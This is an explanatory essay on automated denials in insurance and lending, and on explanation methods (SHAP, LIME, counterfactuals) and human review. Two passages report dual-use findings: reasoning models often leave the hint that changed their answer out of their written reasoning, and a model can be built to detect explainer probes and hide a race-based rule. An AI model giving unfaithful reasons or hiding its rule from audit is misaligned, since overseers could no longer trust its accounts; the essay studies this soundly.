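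Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only doctors and other competent licensed professionals may make those decisions. California already required a clinician to make such denials, but a signature from one of Cigna's doctors might have seemed enough. The new law specifies what the clinician must consider, including the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. It also forbids insurers to use tools that rely solely on group data. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't comply, although a longer review wouldn't prove that she had thought about the case.

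SB 1120 would not have helped Lokken, because he lived in Wisconsin and because federal law displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. Under another federal statute, state insurance laws largely do not apply to employers that pay for their workers' health care themselves.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that 19 insurers refused 12 per cent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14 per cent of those it handled. The insurers reversed 97 per cent of the NaviHealth refusals that were appealed.

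UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 per cent of the denials that its members appealed, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Healthcare Dive attributes the overall reversal rate of 95 per cent largely to UnitedHealth, which received 42 per cent of the appeals. But the other insurers must have reversed about 92 per cent of theirs for the overall rate to be that high.

These figures are poor evidence about nH Predict. They concern admissions, whereas Lokken's family is suing over the end of a stay. UnitedHealth also says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspector general's data. High reversal rates predate UnitedHealth's use of the tool. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018) found that insurers had reversed 75 per cent of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016.

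Nor do the figures show that 95 per cent of refusals were wrong. Out of every 1,000 refusals, patients appealed 180 and insurers reversed 171. Nobody tested the other 820. If every reversal corrected an error and every failed appeal was rightly refused, the share of all refusals that were wrong is

*e* = 0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82 × *u*,

where *u* is the unknown share of unappealed refusals that were wrong.

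| Wrong refusals among those not appealed | Wrong refusals overall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 95% | 95% |

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make *u* lower than 95 per cent. But a patient who is confused after an operation and has no family to help may not appeal, even if her case is strong.

The "90 per cent error rate" often attributed to nH Predict has the same weakness. HEALTH CARE un-covered traces it to the *Lokken* complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials would go untested.

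A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. The patient's doctor may have supplied new evidence. KFF points out that an insurer may also reverse a refusal to keep the case from going to an independent reviewer, because a loss there would hurt the plan's public quality rating. Whatever the cause, UnitedHealthcare almost never upheld a refusal of skilled nursing care once a patient challenged it.

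The same problem affects the figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2024 insurers refused 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests for prior authorisation, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients or their providers appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals and won 80.7 per cent of those appeals, or about 380,000. Nobody appealed about 3.6 million of the refusals.

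A better way to estimate the error rate is to have experts review a sample of all denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general did this for a 2022 report, and 13 per cent of the prior authorisation denials reviewed were wrong, according to the American physical therapists' association (APTA, 2022). That error rate is compatible with a very high reversal rate on appeal. If 13 per cent of the 2024 denials were wrong, and every reversal corrected an error, only about 4 per cent of the unappealed denials would have been wrong. The review covered earlier decisions about many kinds of care, so it can't give the error rate for skilled nursing or for naviHealth. The inspector general plans to examine a sample of case files on post-acute care, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*.

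Reading the files can also show that an insurer's stated reason was false, which counting appeals cannot do. In the 2022 review, insurers had blamed some refusals on missing documentation, but HHS OIG found that the medical records already in the file were enough to support the request. A doctor who believed the insurer would have looked for more paperwork unnecessarily.

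## How are reasons drawn from a model, and are they the true ones?

A reviewer can check whether paperwork is missing by opening the patient's file. When a bank gives "length of credit history" as its reason for refusing a loan, the reason is harder to check because it is a claim about a model's calculation. The usual methods for extracting reasons from a model can give different ones for the same refusal, partly because the methods answer different questions and partly because some describe the model inaccurately.

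### One scorecard, two first reasons

Even a points scorecard, about the simplest model a lender can use, does not show by itself which reason for a denial should rank first. Suppose a lender awards points for three factors and approves anyone who reaches 115. An applicant gets 20 points for credit utilisation (the share of her credit limits she is using), 10 for the age of her accounts and 25 for inquiries (how often she has recently applied for credit). To decide which factor counted most against her, the lender has to compare her points with other people's.

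The CFPB's commentary accepts two comparison groups, among other methods. One is applicants who only just passed, and the other is all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Average, barely approved | Her shortfall | Average, all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 20 | 45 | 25 | 60 | 40 |
| Account age | 10 | 40 | 30 | 35 | 25 |
| Inquiries | 25 | 35 | 10 | 40 | 15 |
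| Total | 55 | 120 | 65 | 135 | 80 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is account age if she is compared with people who barely passed, but utilisation if she is compared with all applicants. Both answers are correct. A letter with room for four reasons could list all three factors, but if the scorecard had fifteen, the choice of comparison group could determine whether a factor appeared at all.

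Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, favour comparing a refused applicant with one close to the cut-off for approval. They argue that a notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and that it should help her see where she fell short. They examine a procedure, designed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that allows such a comparison. But the bank researchers' own example uses an imaginary applicant at a favourable 75th percentile on every factor, which can make an ordinary account age look like a defect.

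A lender that compares a rejected applicant with people near the cut-off must still choose which of them to use. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and was using 53 per cent of her revolving credit, such as credit cards. When they compared her with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. They then compared her with people who had also passed but had payment histories more like hers, and who used 27 per cent of their revolving credit on average. Her use of revolving credit now contributed most, although her record and the model had not changed. The more the comparison group's payment problems resemble hers, the less those problems can explain why the group passed and she did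 not.

### Dividing up a score

A scorecard gives each factor its own points. In a more complicated model, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so no factor has separate points. Lenders then need a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output produced afterwards by a separate method. This is usually a feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) report in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that lenders typically calculate the shares with methods such as SHAP or LIME and list the factors with the largest shares in the denial letter.

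SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among the people who worked on it. Suppose a model puts a customer's risk of default at 30 per cent, and she has two adverse factors, A and B. The model would have put her risk at 5 per cent with neither factor, 7 per cent with only A, and 10 per cent with only B.

How much A adds to the risk depends on whether it is added before or after B. Added first, A raises the risk by 2 points, from 5 to 7, and added after B, it raises the risk by 20 points, from 10 to 30. A's Shapley value is the average of the two, 11 points. B adds 5 points if it comes first and 23 if it comes after A, so its Shapley value is 14. The two values add up to 25, the gap between 5 and 30.

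With *n* factors, the share of factor *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other factors, |*S*| is the number of factors in the set, and *v* is the model's output when only those factors are present. The fraction gives every order of arrival equal weight. Twenty factors form more than a million sets, so programs often estimate the shares instead of working through them all.

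This is a reasonable way to divide 25 points, but the customer probably wants to know what would have got her the loan. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 15 per cent. Her risk would be 10 per cent without A and 7 per cent without B, so removing either factor would be enough. The ranking doesn't show this. If she took each share as the effect of removing that factor, she would subtract 11 or 14 from 30, get 19 or 16, and wrongly conclude that fixing one problem would not be enough.

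Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which the letter omits the most useful factor. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's score (a high score is bad), but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a letter with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting her utilisation alone would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If a credit bureau had recorded her utilisation wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

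A lender could instead rank factors by how much the score changes when each is removed on its own. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that this fails when a model applies a single penalty for having either or both of two factors. If an applicant has both, removing one leaves the score unchanged, so the method attributes the penalty to neither factor, even though they caused it.

To calculate a score "without" a factor like income, a program substitutes another value, such as an average or the income of an approved applicant. Each factor's share depends on which substitute is chosen. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a customer's card balance, limit and utilisation as a single item because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three would create a record that no applicant could have.

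### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, describes how a model behaves on records similar to one person's. It makes many altered copies of the person's record, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. It takes the size of each factor's coefficient in the formula as that factor's importance.

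The result depends on how similar a copy must be to the customer's record to count. The customer with factors A and B has only four possible records. If the program gives all four equal weight, the best-fitting formula assigns 11 points to A and 14 to B, the same as the Shapley values. If it uses only her own record and the two that differ from it in one factor, the formula assigns 20 points to A and 23 to B. These numbers correctly show how much her risk would fall if she removed either factor alone, but the same formula puts the risk of someone with neither factor at minus 13 per cent.

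A counterfactual explanation, such as "We would have approved the loan if your rent had been below 1,450", tells an applicant what would have led to approval. The bank usually looks for the smallest change that would have been enough. It doesn't have to divide the score among the factors behind it or describe the inside of the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the case for this approach in *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box* (2017).

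The bank could tell the customer that she would have got the loan without A, or without B. It can check whether each statement is true by running the altered record through the model.

However, a true counterfactual may leave out the factor that mattered most. If her risk had been 15.5 per cent, a trivial factor worth one point could have changed the decision, even if missed payments accounted for nearly all the rest. There may also be dozens of changes to choose from. To find the smallest, the bank has to decide whether owing 2,000 less is a smaller change than staying a year longer in a job, and it could pick the change that embarrasses it least.

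### Do the explanations describe the model?

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed. One reason to doubt it is that explanation methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, documented this across six methods, four datasets and eight models, and found no principled way in which practitioners chose between conflicting explanations. Two explanations can differ without either being wrong, as LIME's two answers for the same customer did. But a lender who sees several sets of reasons and has no rule for choosing between them can pick the most convenient set.

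*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study with the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab, reports the most relevant test for lenders. The researchers used American credit records from 2009 to 2017. They selected 3,000 credit card applicants to whom one of their models gave a risk of default above 10 per cent, and treated these applicants as refused. Five companies that sell explanation tools each named four factors behind every refusal. The researchers also tested four open-source tools.

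Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named factors. If those factors explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse that applicant too. In the second, they changed the four factors in the original applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The table gives average results for complex models, which used hundreds of factors.

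| Method of choosing four factors | Neighbours the model would approve | Change in predicted risk | Refused applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest shares against the applicant | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

The factors SHAP picked clearly affected the model's score. Changing them lowered the risk by more than changing closely correlated factors did, so SHAP wasn't just picking near-duplicates of the factors that mattered. LIME did little better than chance on these models. Even with SHAP, changing all four factors got only about one in eight refused applicants approved. In a model with hundreds of factors, the four most important may account for a small part of the refusal.

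Small choices in how a lender used SHAP mattered too. Some tools ranked factors by the size of their shares and ignored whether each share counted for or against the applicant. These tools did worse on complex models. For example, an applicant's high income might have a large share because it lowered her risk, and a tool that looked only at size could then list it as a reason for refusing her.

The SHAP tools that ranked factors by how much they counted against the applicant agreed with one another on an average of only 1.8 of the four factors for complex models, compared with 2.4 for a simple logistic model. Some of the disagreement was over details, such as whether a payment was 30 or 60 days late. When the researchers grouped similar factors, agreement on complex models rose to about 2.3. Lenders group factors in much the same way when they write their letters, so applicants would see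 somewhat less disagreement than the tools produce.

The two tests sometimes favoured different methods. On the logistic model, the SHAP tools did better on the test with neighbours (9 per cent approved, against 18 per cent for LIME), but LIME's factors lowered the predicted risk by more (12 points, against 7). Shanklin and colleagues show mathematically that published tests of faithfulness can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

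Suppose a model starts everyone at a 5 per cent risk. It adds 10 percentage points for missed payments, a past default or both, and 8 points only if someone has both a short credit history and high utilisation. A customer with all four problems has a risk of 23 per cent.

One test of an explanation keeps only the factor it cites. "Missed payments" does well on this test, because that factor alone produces a risk of 15 per cent, while high utilisation alone leaves the risk at 5 per cent. Another test removes only the cited factor. "Missed payments" does badly here, because the past default still keeps the risk at 23 per cent, while removing high utilisation lowers it to 15 per cent.

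Shanklin and colleagues conclude that we can't judge whether an explanation is faithful until we specify what it claims. A bank that writes "this was enough to refuse you" needs a different test from one that writes "without this we would have approved you". This seems right, and it means a bare list of factors is hard to check, because the list makes neither claim. But LIME did poorly on both tests for the complex models, so the need to specify a claim doesn't excuse its results there.

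### Explanations designed to mislead

A lender might also want the explanation to be wrong, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes how to arrange this. LIME and SHAP both test a model on altered records, many of which look unlike any real person's, such as one in which utilisation doesn't match the balance and limit. A dishonest developer can train a detector to spot these records, then have the system decide by race when a record looks real and by something harmless when it looks artificial. LIME and SHAP mostly test the harmless rule, so they report that one.

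Slack and colleagues demonstrated the trick on data about COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case. Other researchers have looked for defences, including a method called *SHLIME* (2025). An examiner with access to real decisions could bypass the explanation and compare refusal rates for people of different races with otherwise similar records. A refused customer cannot make that comparison, because she has only her own letter.

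### Reasons that offer nothing to change

A faithful explanation can still be useless to someone who wants to be approved next time. Cheon and colleagues call this "reasons without recourse". In one of their examples, SHAP produced four reasons for refusing a borrower. She could not change some of them, such as her age, and changing any one of the others, such as her credit utilisation, would not have been enough to get her approved. A change in her monthly income or number of credit lines, which SHAP left out, could have been enough.

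One proposal is to rank factors by a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to a factor that would lead to approval. In its example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. The model would approve him with two loans or none, but oddly not with one, so the number of loans scores two-thirds. Having a guarantor scores 1 because finding one would always lead to approval, and his age scores 0 because no possible change to it would.

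Some people can do nothing to change a model's decision. Cheon and colleagues describe a model with two inputs, whether someone is at least 60 and whether she has at least 60,000 in savings. The most accurate version rejects everyone 60 or older, whatever their savings. If a lender told a 65-year-old that her savings were too low, she might save for years and be rejected again.

Cheon and colleagues suggest that companies could withhold explanations in these cases and alert developers or regulators. An American lender can't withhold its reasons, and probably shouldn't be able to. The 65-year-old could use the true reason to complain about the model or to stop wasting her time. A lender can use the responsiveness score to identify which reasons will not help, but the score cannot replace the reasons for the refusal.

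Blattner and Spiess also asked the companies for a realistic route to approval within a year. For a complex model built from many decision trees, the tools proposed an average of 62 changes per person, which got only 36 per cent of people approved. One tool got 98 per cent approved, but with an average of 235 changes. For the logistic model, another tool got everyone approved with only four changes, but about half of them were larger than any the researchers had seen people make in a year.

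Many of the 3,000 applicants were far above the limit, so these figures would look better for people who only just failed. For about a third of applicants, none of the factors in the route to approval were among the reasons for the refusal. A lender that wants to give both the reasons and the route therefore can't rely on one list.

It is also easier to change one number in a file than in real life, where changing it may change others. Blattner and Spiess give the example of someone who follows advice to pay down his credit cards but does so with a personal loan, which the model may then count against him.

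### When equally accurate models refuse different people

A reason can be true of one model and false of another that is just as accurate. Two models that each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases never disagree if they make those mistakes about the same people, but they disagree in 200 cases if they make them about entirely different people.

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes this problem, predictive multiplicity, from procedural multiplicity, in which models reach equally accurate predictions by different routes. Procedural multiplicity affects the reasons in the letter even if every model would refuse the customer. When Blattner and Spiess applied the same kind of SHAP tool to their two most complex models, the reasons for a given applicant overlapped by only 30 per cent.

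*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) warns that a lender faces a compliance risk if its explanations vary significantly each time it recalibrates its model. An examiner may well be suspicious if the reasons keep changing. But stable reasons aren't necessarily true. If the new model puts less weight on missed payments, a letter that still cites them would be wrong, even though it is consistent with earlier letters.

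Lee and colleagues note that when the outcome depends on which of several equally defensible models an organisation uses, the decision becomes hard to justify on substantive grounds. The bank can truthfully tell a customer that her account age counted against her, even if she would have got the loan had the developer started from a slightly different sample of past borrowers. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares such choices to a coin flip by the developer, and describes them as most worrying where people have no equivalent opportunity elsewhere. A borrower can try another bank, but a man whose state has cut his home care can't apply to another state's programme without moving.

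How often models disagree about the same person varies. In college admissions, Lee and colleagues found that most applicants' scores differed between models, though many of the differences may have been small. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that similarly accurate models of reoffending agreed about individuals much more than the theoretical worst case would suggest. It recommends giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of these models assigns.

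A bank could do the same and refuse only applicants who fail under all its models. It would approve more loans, including some bad ones, unless it lowered its limit to compensate. The model most favourable to a refused applicant would also be a natural source of reasons, since she failed even under that one.

### Should lenders use models that need no explaining?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use interpretable models, such as scorecards or short lists of rules, which people can follow directly. She reasoned that an explanation which matched a complicated model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere.

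This argument is persuasive about LIME, which replaces the model with a simpler formula. It is less persuasive about a single statement such as "Without B we would have approved you", which is completely true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model.

Rudin also thinks that a carefully built simple model is often about as accurate as a complicated one when the data are well organised and the factors meaningful, as they are in most credit files. Multiplicity supports her view, because if a great many models are about equally accurate, there is a fair chance that one of them is simple. The recidivism study offers some evidence too, since its interpretable models improved predictive performance, narrowed differences in error rates between groups and ensured that a prisoner's progress in rehabilitation lowered his score.

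One reply is that results about prisoners don't settle the question for lenders, who may have hundreds of factors to work with. Blattner and Spiess think machine learning could increase access to credit by identifying more of the people who would repay. If they are right, a lender that insists on a simple model will refuse some reliable borrowers, and a clear explanation does little to make up for a loan they should have received. They warn against reading their results as an argument against complex models, though they did not test how well inherently interpretable models serve applicants.

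A bank can at least calculate the cost of lower accuracy. With the earlier figures (100 earned on a good loan, 900 lost on a bad one), it loses 1,000 each time a defaulter takes the place of a reliable borrower. If a simpler model lets in five more defaulters per 1,000 loans, the bank loses an extra 5 per loan. It should compare this with the cost of producing and checking explanations for the complicated model. Rudin accepts that a good interpretable model can take more expertise and computing to build. Vendors have less reason to pay for that work, since a model that customers can read is easier to copy.

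An interpretable model would remove any doubt about what the lender's system computed, but it would not settle which reason comes first. The scorecard with a cut-off of 115 is as interpretable as a model can be, and its reasons can still be ranked in two ways. An interpretable model also would not guarantee applicants a way to be approved. The model that refuses everyone over 60 is easy to interpret because it has only two inputs, but applicants over 60 can do nothing to be approved.

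### When a language model writes the reasons

Language models can turn a list of factors into readable sentences. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes a setup in which a separate model first makes the prediction. The language model then receives the three factors with the largest SHAP values, the person's figures, typical figures for accepted people, the predicted risk and the threshold. Its task is to write an account tailored to that person.

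Such a letter can't be more faithful than the list of factors it is based on. The prompt uses the three factors with the largest effects in either direction, the selection method that did worse in Blattner and Spiess's tests. It does state the direction of each effect, but a careless summary could still present a factor that helped an applicant as a reason for denying her.

The prompt also includes protected attributes, such as sex or race, and a note that the prediction did not use them. The paper is about social disparities in the resulting explanations. A man and a woman with otherwise identical files should get identical reasons, but the language model could write them different letters because the prompt includes their sex. A bank can test for this by changing only the protected attribute and comparing the letters.

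Fluent writing can also add claims that nobody has checked. A language model given "high credit utilisation" might write that the customer seems to be struggling with her finances, which the risk model did not compute. A fixed phrase for each factor is duller, but it can't add claims, and the bank only has to check each phrase once.

The problem is deeper if the language model recommended the refusal itself and then explains why, because its explanation may leave out what led to the recommendation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer. They put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

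Newer models have replaced both, and the rates may have changed. A question with a planted hint is also quite unlike a loan file. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a plausible explanation gives the real reason for a decision. People in the experiment with the swapped photographs similarly gave sincere reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

A bank can run a comparable test on its own system by submitting the same application twice with only the address changed. If the recommendation changes from approval to refusal and the written reasons mention only income, the reasons have left out the effect of the address. The bank would need to run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Passing the test for addresses would not show whether the reasons leave out the effect of accents, employers or anything else the bank had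 not varied.

### What each method can truthfully put in a letter

Each method supports some sentences and not others, even when it works as intended.

| Source of the reasons | What the bank can truthfully write | What it can't infer from this method |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | "Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, you lost most points on account age" | That account age would come first in every comparison |
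| Shapley values | "These factors account for the largest shares of the gap between your risk and that of our comparison group" | That removing a factor would lower the risk by its share |
| LIME | "For applicants very similar to you, our model's estimate is roughly higher when this factor is present", if tests confirm it | That the model uses LIME's formula |
| Counterfactual explanation | "We would have approved this application if your debts had been 2,000 lower" | That debt was the main reason, or that a later application will succeed |
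| Language model given a list of factors | Whatever the method behind the list supports, once someone has checked the wording | Anything the language model added |
| Language model explaining its own recommendation | Nothing about the operative reason, unless separate tests support it | That its stated reasoning produced the recommendation |

For the customer with a 30 per cent risk, the bank could name both A and B and add that it would have approved her if either one had been absent. To know this, it would have to run her record through the model twice more, once without A and once without B.

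## Can explanations and human review restore independent judgement?

A bank that knows which factors its model counted against a customer can show them to the loan officer as well as to her. If he sees "existing debts: 6 points" beside the red light, he might notice that she has no debts. The bank can also change the review process, for instance by making him judge the file before he sees the light. In studies, explanations have often failed to help people catch a model's mistakes, and have sometimes led them to miss more. Some changes to the review process have helped, but only partly.

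### Does an explanation help people catch a wrong score?

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in many early experiments where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the model was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with a model's help, while the model alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that made people agree with such a model more often would have improved their results, whether or not they understood its explanations.

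Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the model were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews highlighted the words that had most influenced the model.

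On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, the explanations helped people when the model was right and misled them when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

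The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on these reviews without help, and the researchers suspect that participants grew wary after seeing a few. The participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. A loan officer doesn't learn whether he was right to refuse a customer, so he has less chance to grow wary.

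Explanatory phrases that a person had picked out did not lead to significantly better decisions than computed ones, so poor explanations may not be to blame. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the opposite answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. An officer who doubts a score still has to work out the right decision.

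Models that people can read without a separate explanation have a similar problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats. Everyone who had a model's help saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted price. Some could also see the formula behind the prediction, which added $350,000 for every bathroom.

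People who saw the formula of a two-factor model were better at guessing its predictions than people who saw only the output of an eight-factor model, so they understood their model better. But they followed its predictions no more closely, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates for ordinary flats more accurate.

The researchers then showed everyone a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was much too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who could not, and a second experiment with 750 new participants gave the same result. The odd layout was on the screen in every version, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail in the formula distracted people from it. In the fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual layout, and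 the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

A bank could repeat this mistake by showing its officer the full calculation for the customer whose rent he mistyped as 1,900 instead of 900. He could feel reassured after confirming that the model had multiplied 1,900 by the right number.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measured how badly people can perform when wrong advice comes with an explanation. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75 per cent of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested substitutes, with figures for the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. Some participants also had to complete an extra step meant to make them think. The table shows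 how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and an extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Everyone in this experiment who saw the AI's suggestions also saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall from 49 to 8 per cent came from the explanation rather than from the advice. But the explanation clearly did not protect people from the AI's mistake. The figures for carbohydrates and flavour described the substitutes, whereas the mistake came earlier, when the AI failed to recognise the starchiest food on the plate. Anyone who compared its list of ingredients with the photograph could have seen that this food was missing.

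Ziadeh and Knoche compared 37 studies for their 2025 survey and found that they often contradict one another. In some, counterfactual explanations made people feel better informed and consider a recommendation for longer, while in others they only added mental work. Documents describing a model's training data and known biases reduced automation bias in some experiments and had no effect in others. The survey suggests that the results depend on the task and on who does it. For example, specialists make less use of an explanation of a single recommendation because they can often decide from the raw data. The earlier experiments therefore don't show that explanations never help.

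### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The paper on the meal experiment suggests that people rarely weigh each explanation because doing so takes effort. They may instead form a general view of how good the system is, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) is more hopeful. It argues that tasks and explanations differ in how much mental effort they demand, and presents evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance even without an extra step that forces people to think. In its maze experiments, people followed a simulated AI's wrong answers less often when the explanation made a difficult maze easier to check, and also when a right answer earned them more money.

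One can express the reviewer's choice as a simple inequality. He will find a check worth making if

*q* × *d* × *V* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance, as he sees it, that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *V* is how much time he would give up to catch one, and *c* is how long the check takes.

Suppose an officer would spend up to an hour to catch an error and thinks that one recommendation in ten is wrong. Reading the whole file takes ten minutes and would reveal 80 per cent of errors. The check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 60, or 4.8 minutes, to him, so he skips it. If the screen shows the rent the model used, 1,900, beside the lease, he can compare the two in a minute. Even if this reveals only 30 per cent of errors, it is worth 1.8 minutes to him, so he does it.

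But a polished explanation may also persuade the reviewer that only three recommendations in 100 are wrong. The quick check is then worth only about half a minute of his time, which is less than it takes, so he skips that too. An explanation can therefore make checking quicker and still reduce how much he checks.

Employers also affect whether reviewers benefit from checking a model's output. If a manager rates a nurse on how closely she keeps to a predicted discharge date, checking the prediction may be against her interests, however well it is explained.

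Not every error is one that an explanation can make cheap to check.

| What is wrong | What the reviewer would need to see | Can she check it in this case? |
|---|---|---|
| The officer mistyped the rent | The figure the model used, beside the lease | Yes, quickly |
| The model ignores a relevant condition, such as cerebral palsy | A list of the conditions it counts | Yes, if she knows the person's condition |
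| The case is unlike those the model learned from | A warning, and the feature that makes the case unusual | Partly |
| The model gives a factor too much weight | Results for many past cases | No |
| The agency set the hours for a tier badly | The data behind the table of hours | No |

Lenders' tools typically produce a list of the factors that raised a score most, which doesn't give her much of this. The list would help with the mistyped rent if it included the figure the model used.

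### Judging the case before seeing the score

The extra step in the meal experiment took three forms. Some people chose their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, and a third group had to wait 30 seconds for it. With these steps, people followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent without them. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forms, so their result supports interrupting people in general more than it supports having them judge first.

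Other evidence more specifically supports having people judge a case before they see the model's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research, including work on predicting loan defaults, in which people made better decisions if they saw the recommendation only after deciding for themselves. In the third experiment on flats, 1,000 people estimated the price of every flat before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than people in the first two experiments had. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared separate experiments and did not randomly assign people to judge first or not.

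A score can still influence reviewers who make their own judgement before seeing it. When Rosbach and colleagues tested pathologists, the AI's estimate influenced the pathologists' final answers almost as much as the estimates they had first made alone.

A recorded first judgement also helps an organisation give reasons. Suppose the officer who averaged his own estimate with the model's had first written down his estimate and his grounds for it. The bank would know that the score had made the difference, and that the letter should include the factors behind the score. If he had instead found good grounds for refusing the applicant before he saw the score, he could honestly give those as his own reasons.

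The procedure only works if the reviewer doesn't already know the model's result. If a bank sends him only red cases, he can infer the light from receiving the file, as the Dutch benefits officials could. The bank would have to include some green cases and stop him from changing his first judgement after he sees the score. A bank that can't afford to review every refusal this way could review a random tenth of them. That would show how often the score changes the outcome, but it would not help the other nine-tenths of refused customers.

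Staff may also dislike the extra steps. In the meal experiment, people tended to rely less on wrong advice when they used the designs they liked and trusted less. A manager who picks the procedure staff rate most highly may therefore pick the one with which they catch the fewest errors. The extra steps also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than they helped those who don't.

### Access to the file and time to read it

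Reviewers seem to need access to the underlying file, but access alone isn't enough. The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County offers some support for giving them access. Its workers could open the original records and corrected some faulty scores, though nobody could test whether that access was the reason. In the study of flats, everyone could see that one flat had three bathrooms and one bedroom, but many people needed a note before they gave this proper weight.

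A bank could add similar notes to its files, such as "no previous customer had this combination of income and rent". Such a warning reveals only errors that make a case look unusual. An incorrect rent of 1,900 may look ordinary, in which case the software would not flag it unless it also compared the figure with the lease.

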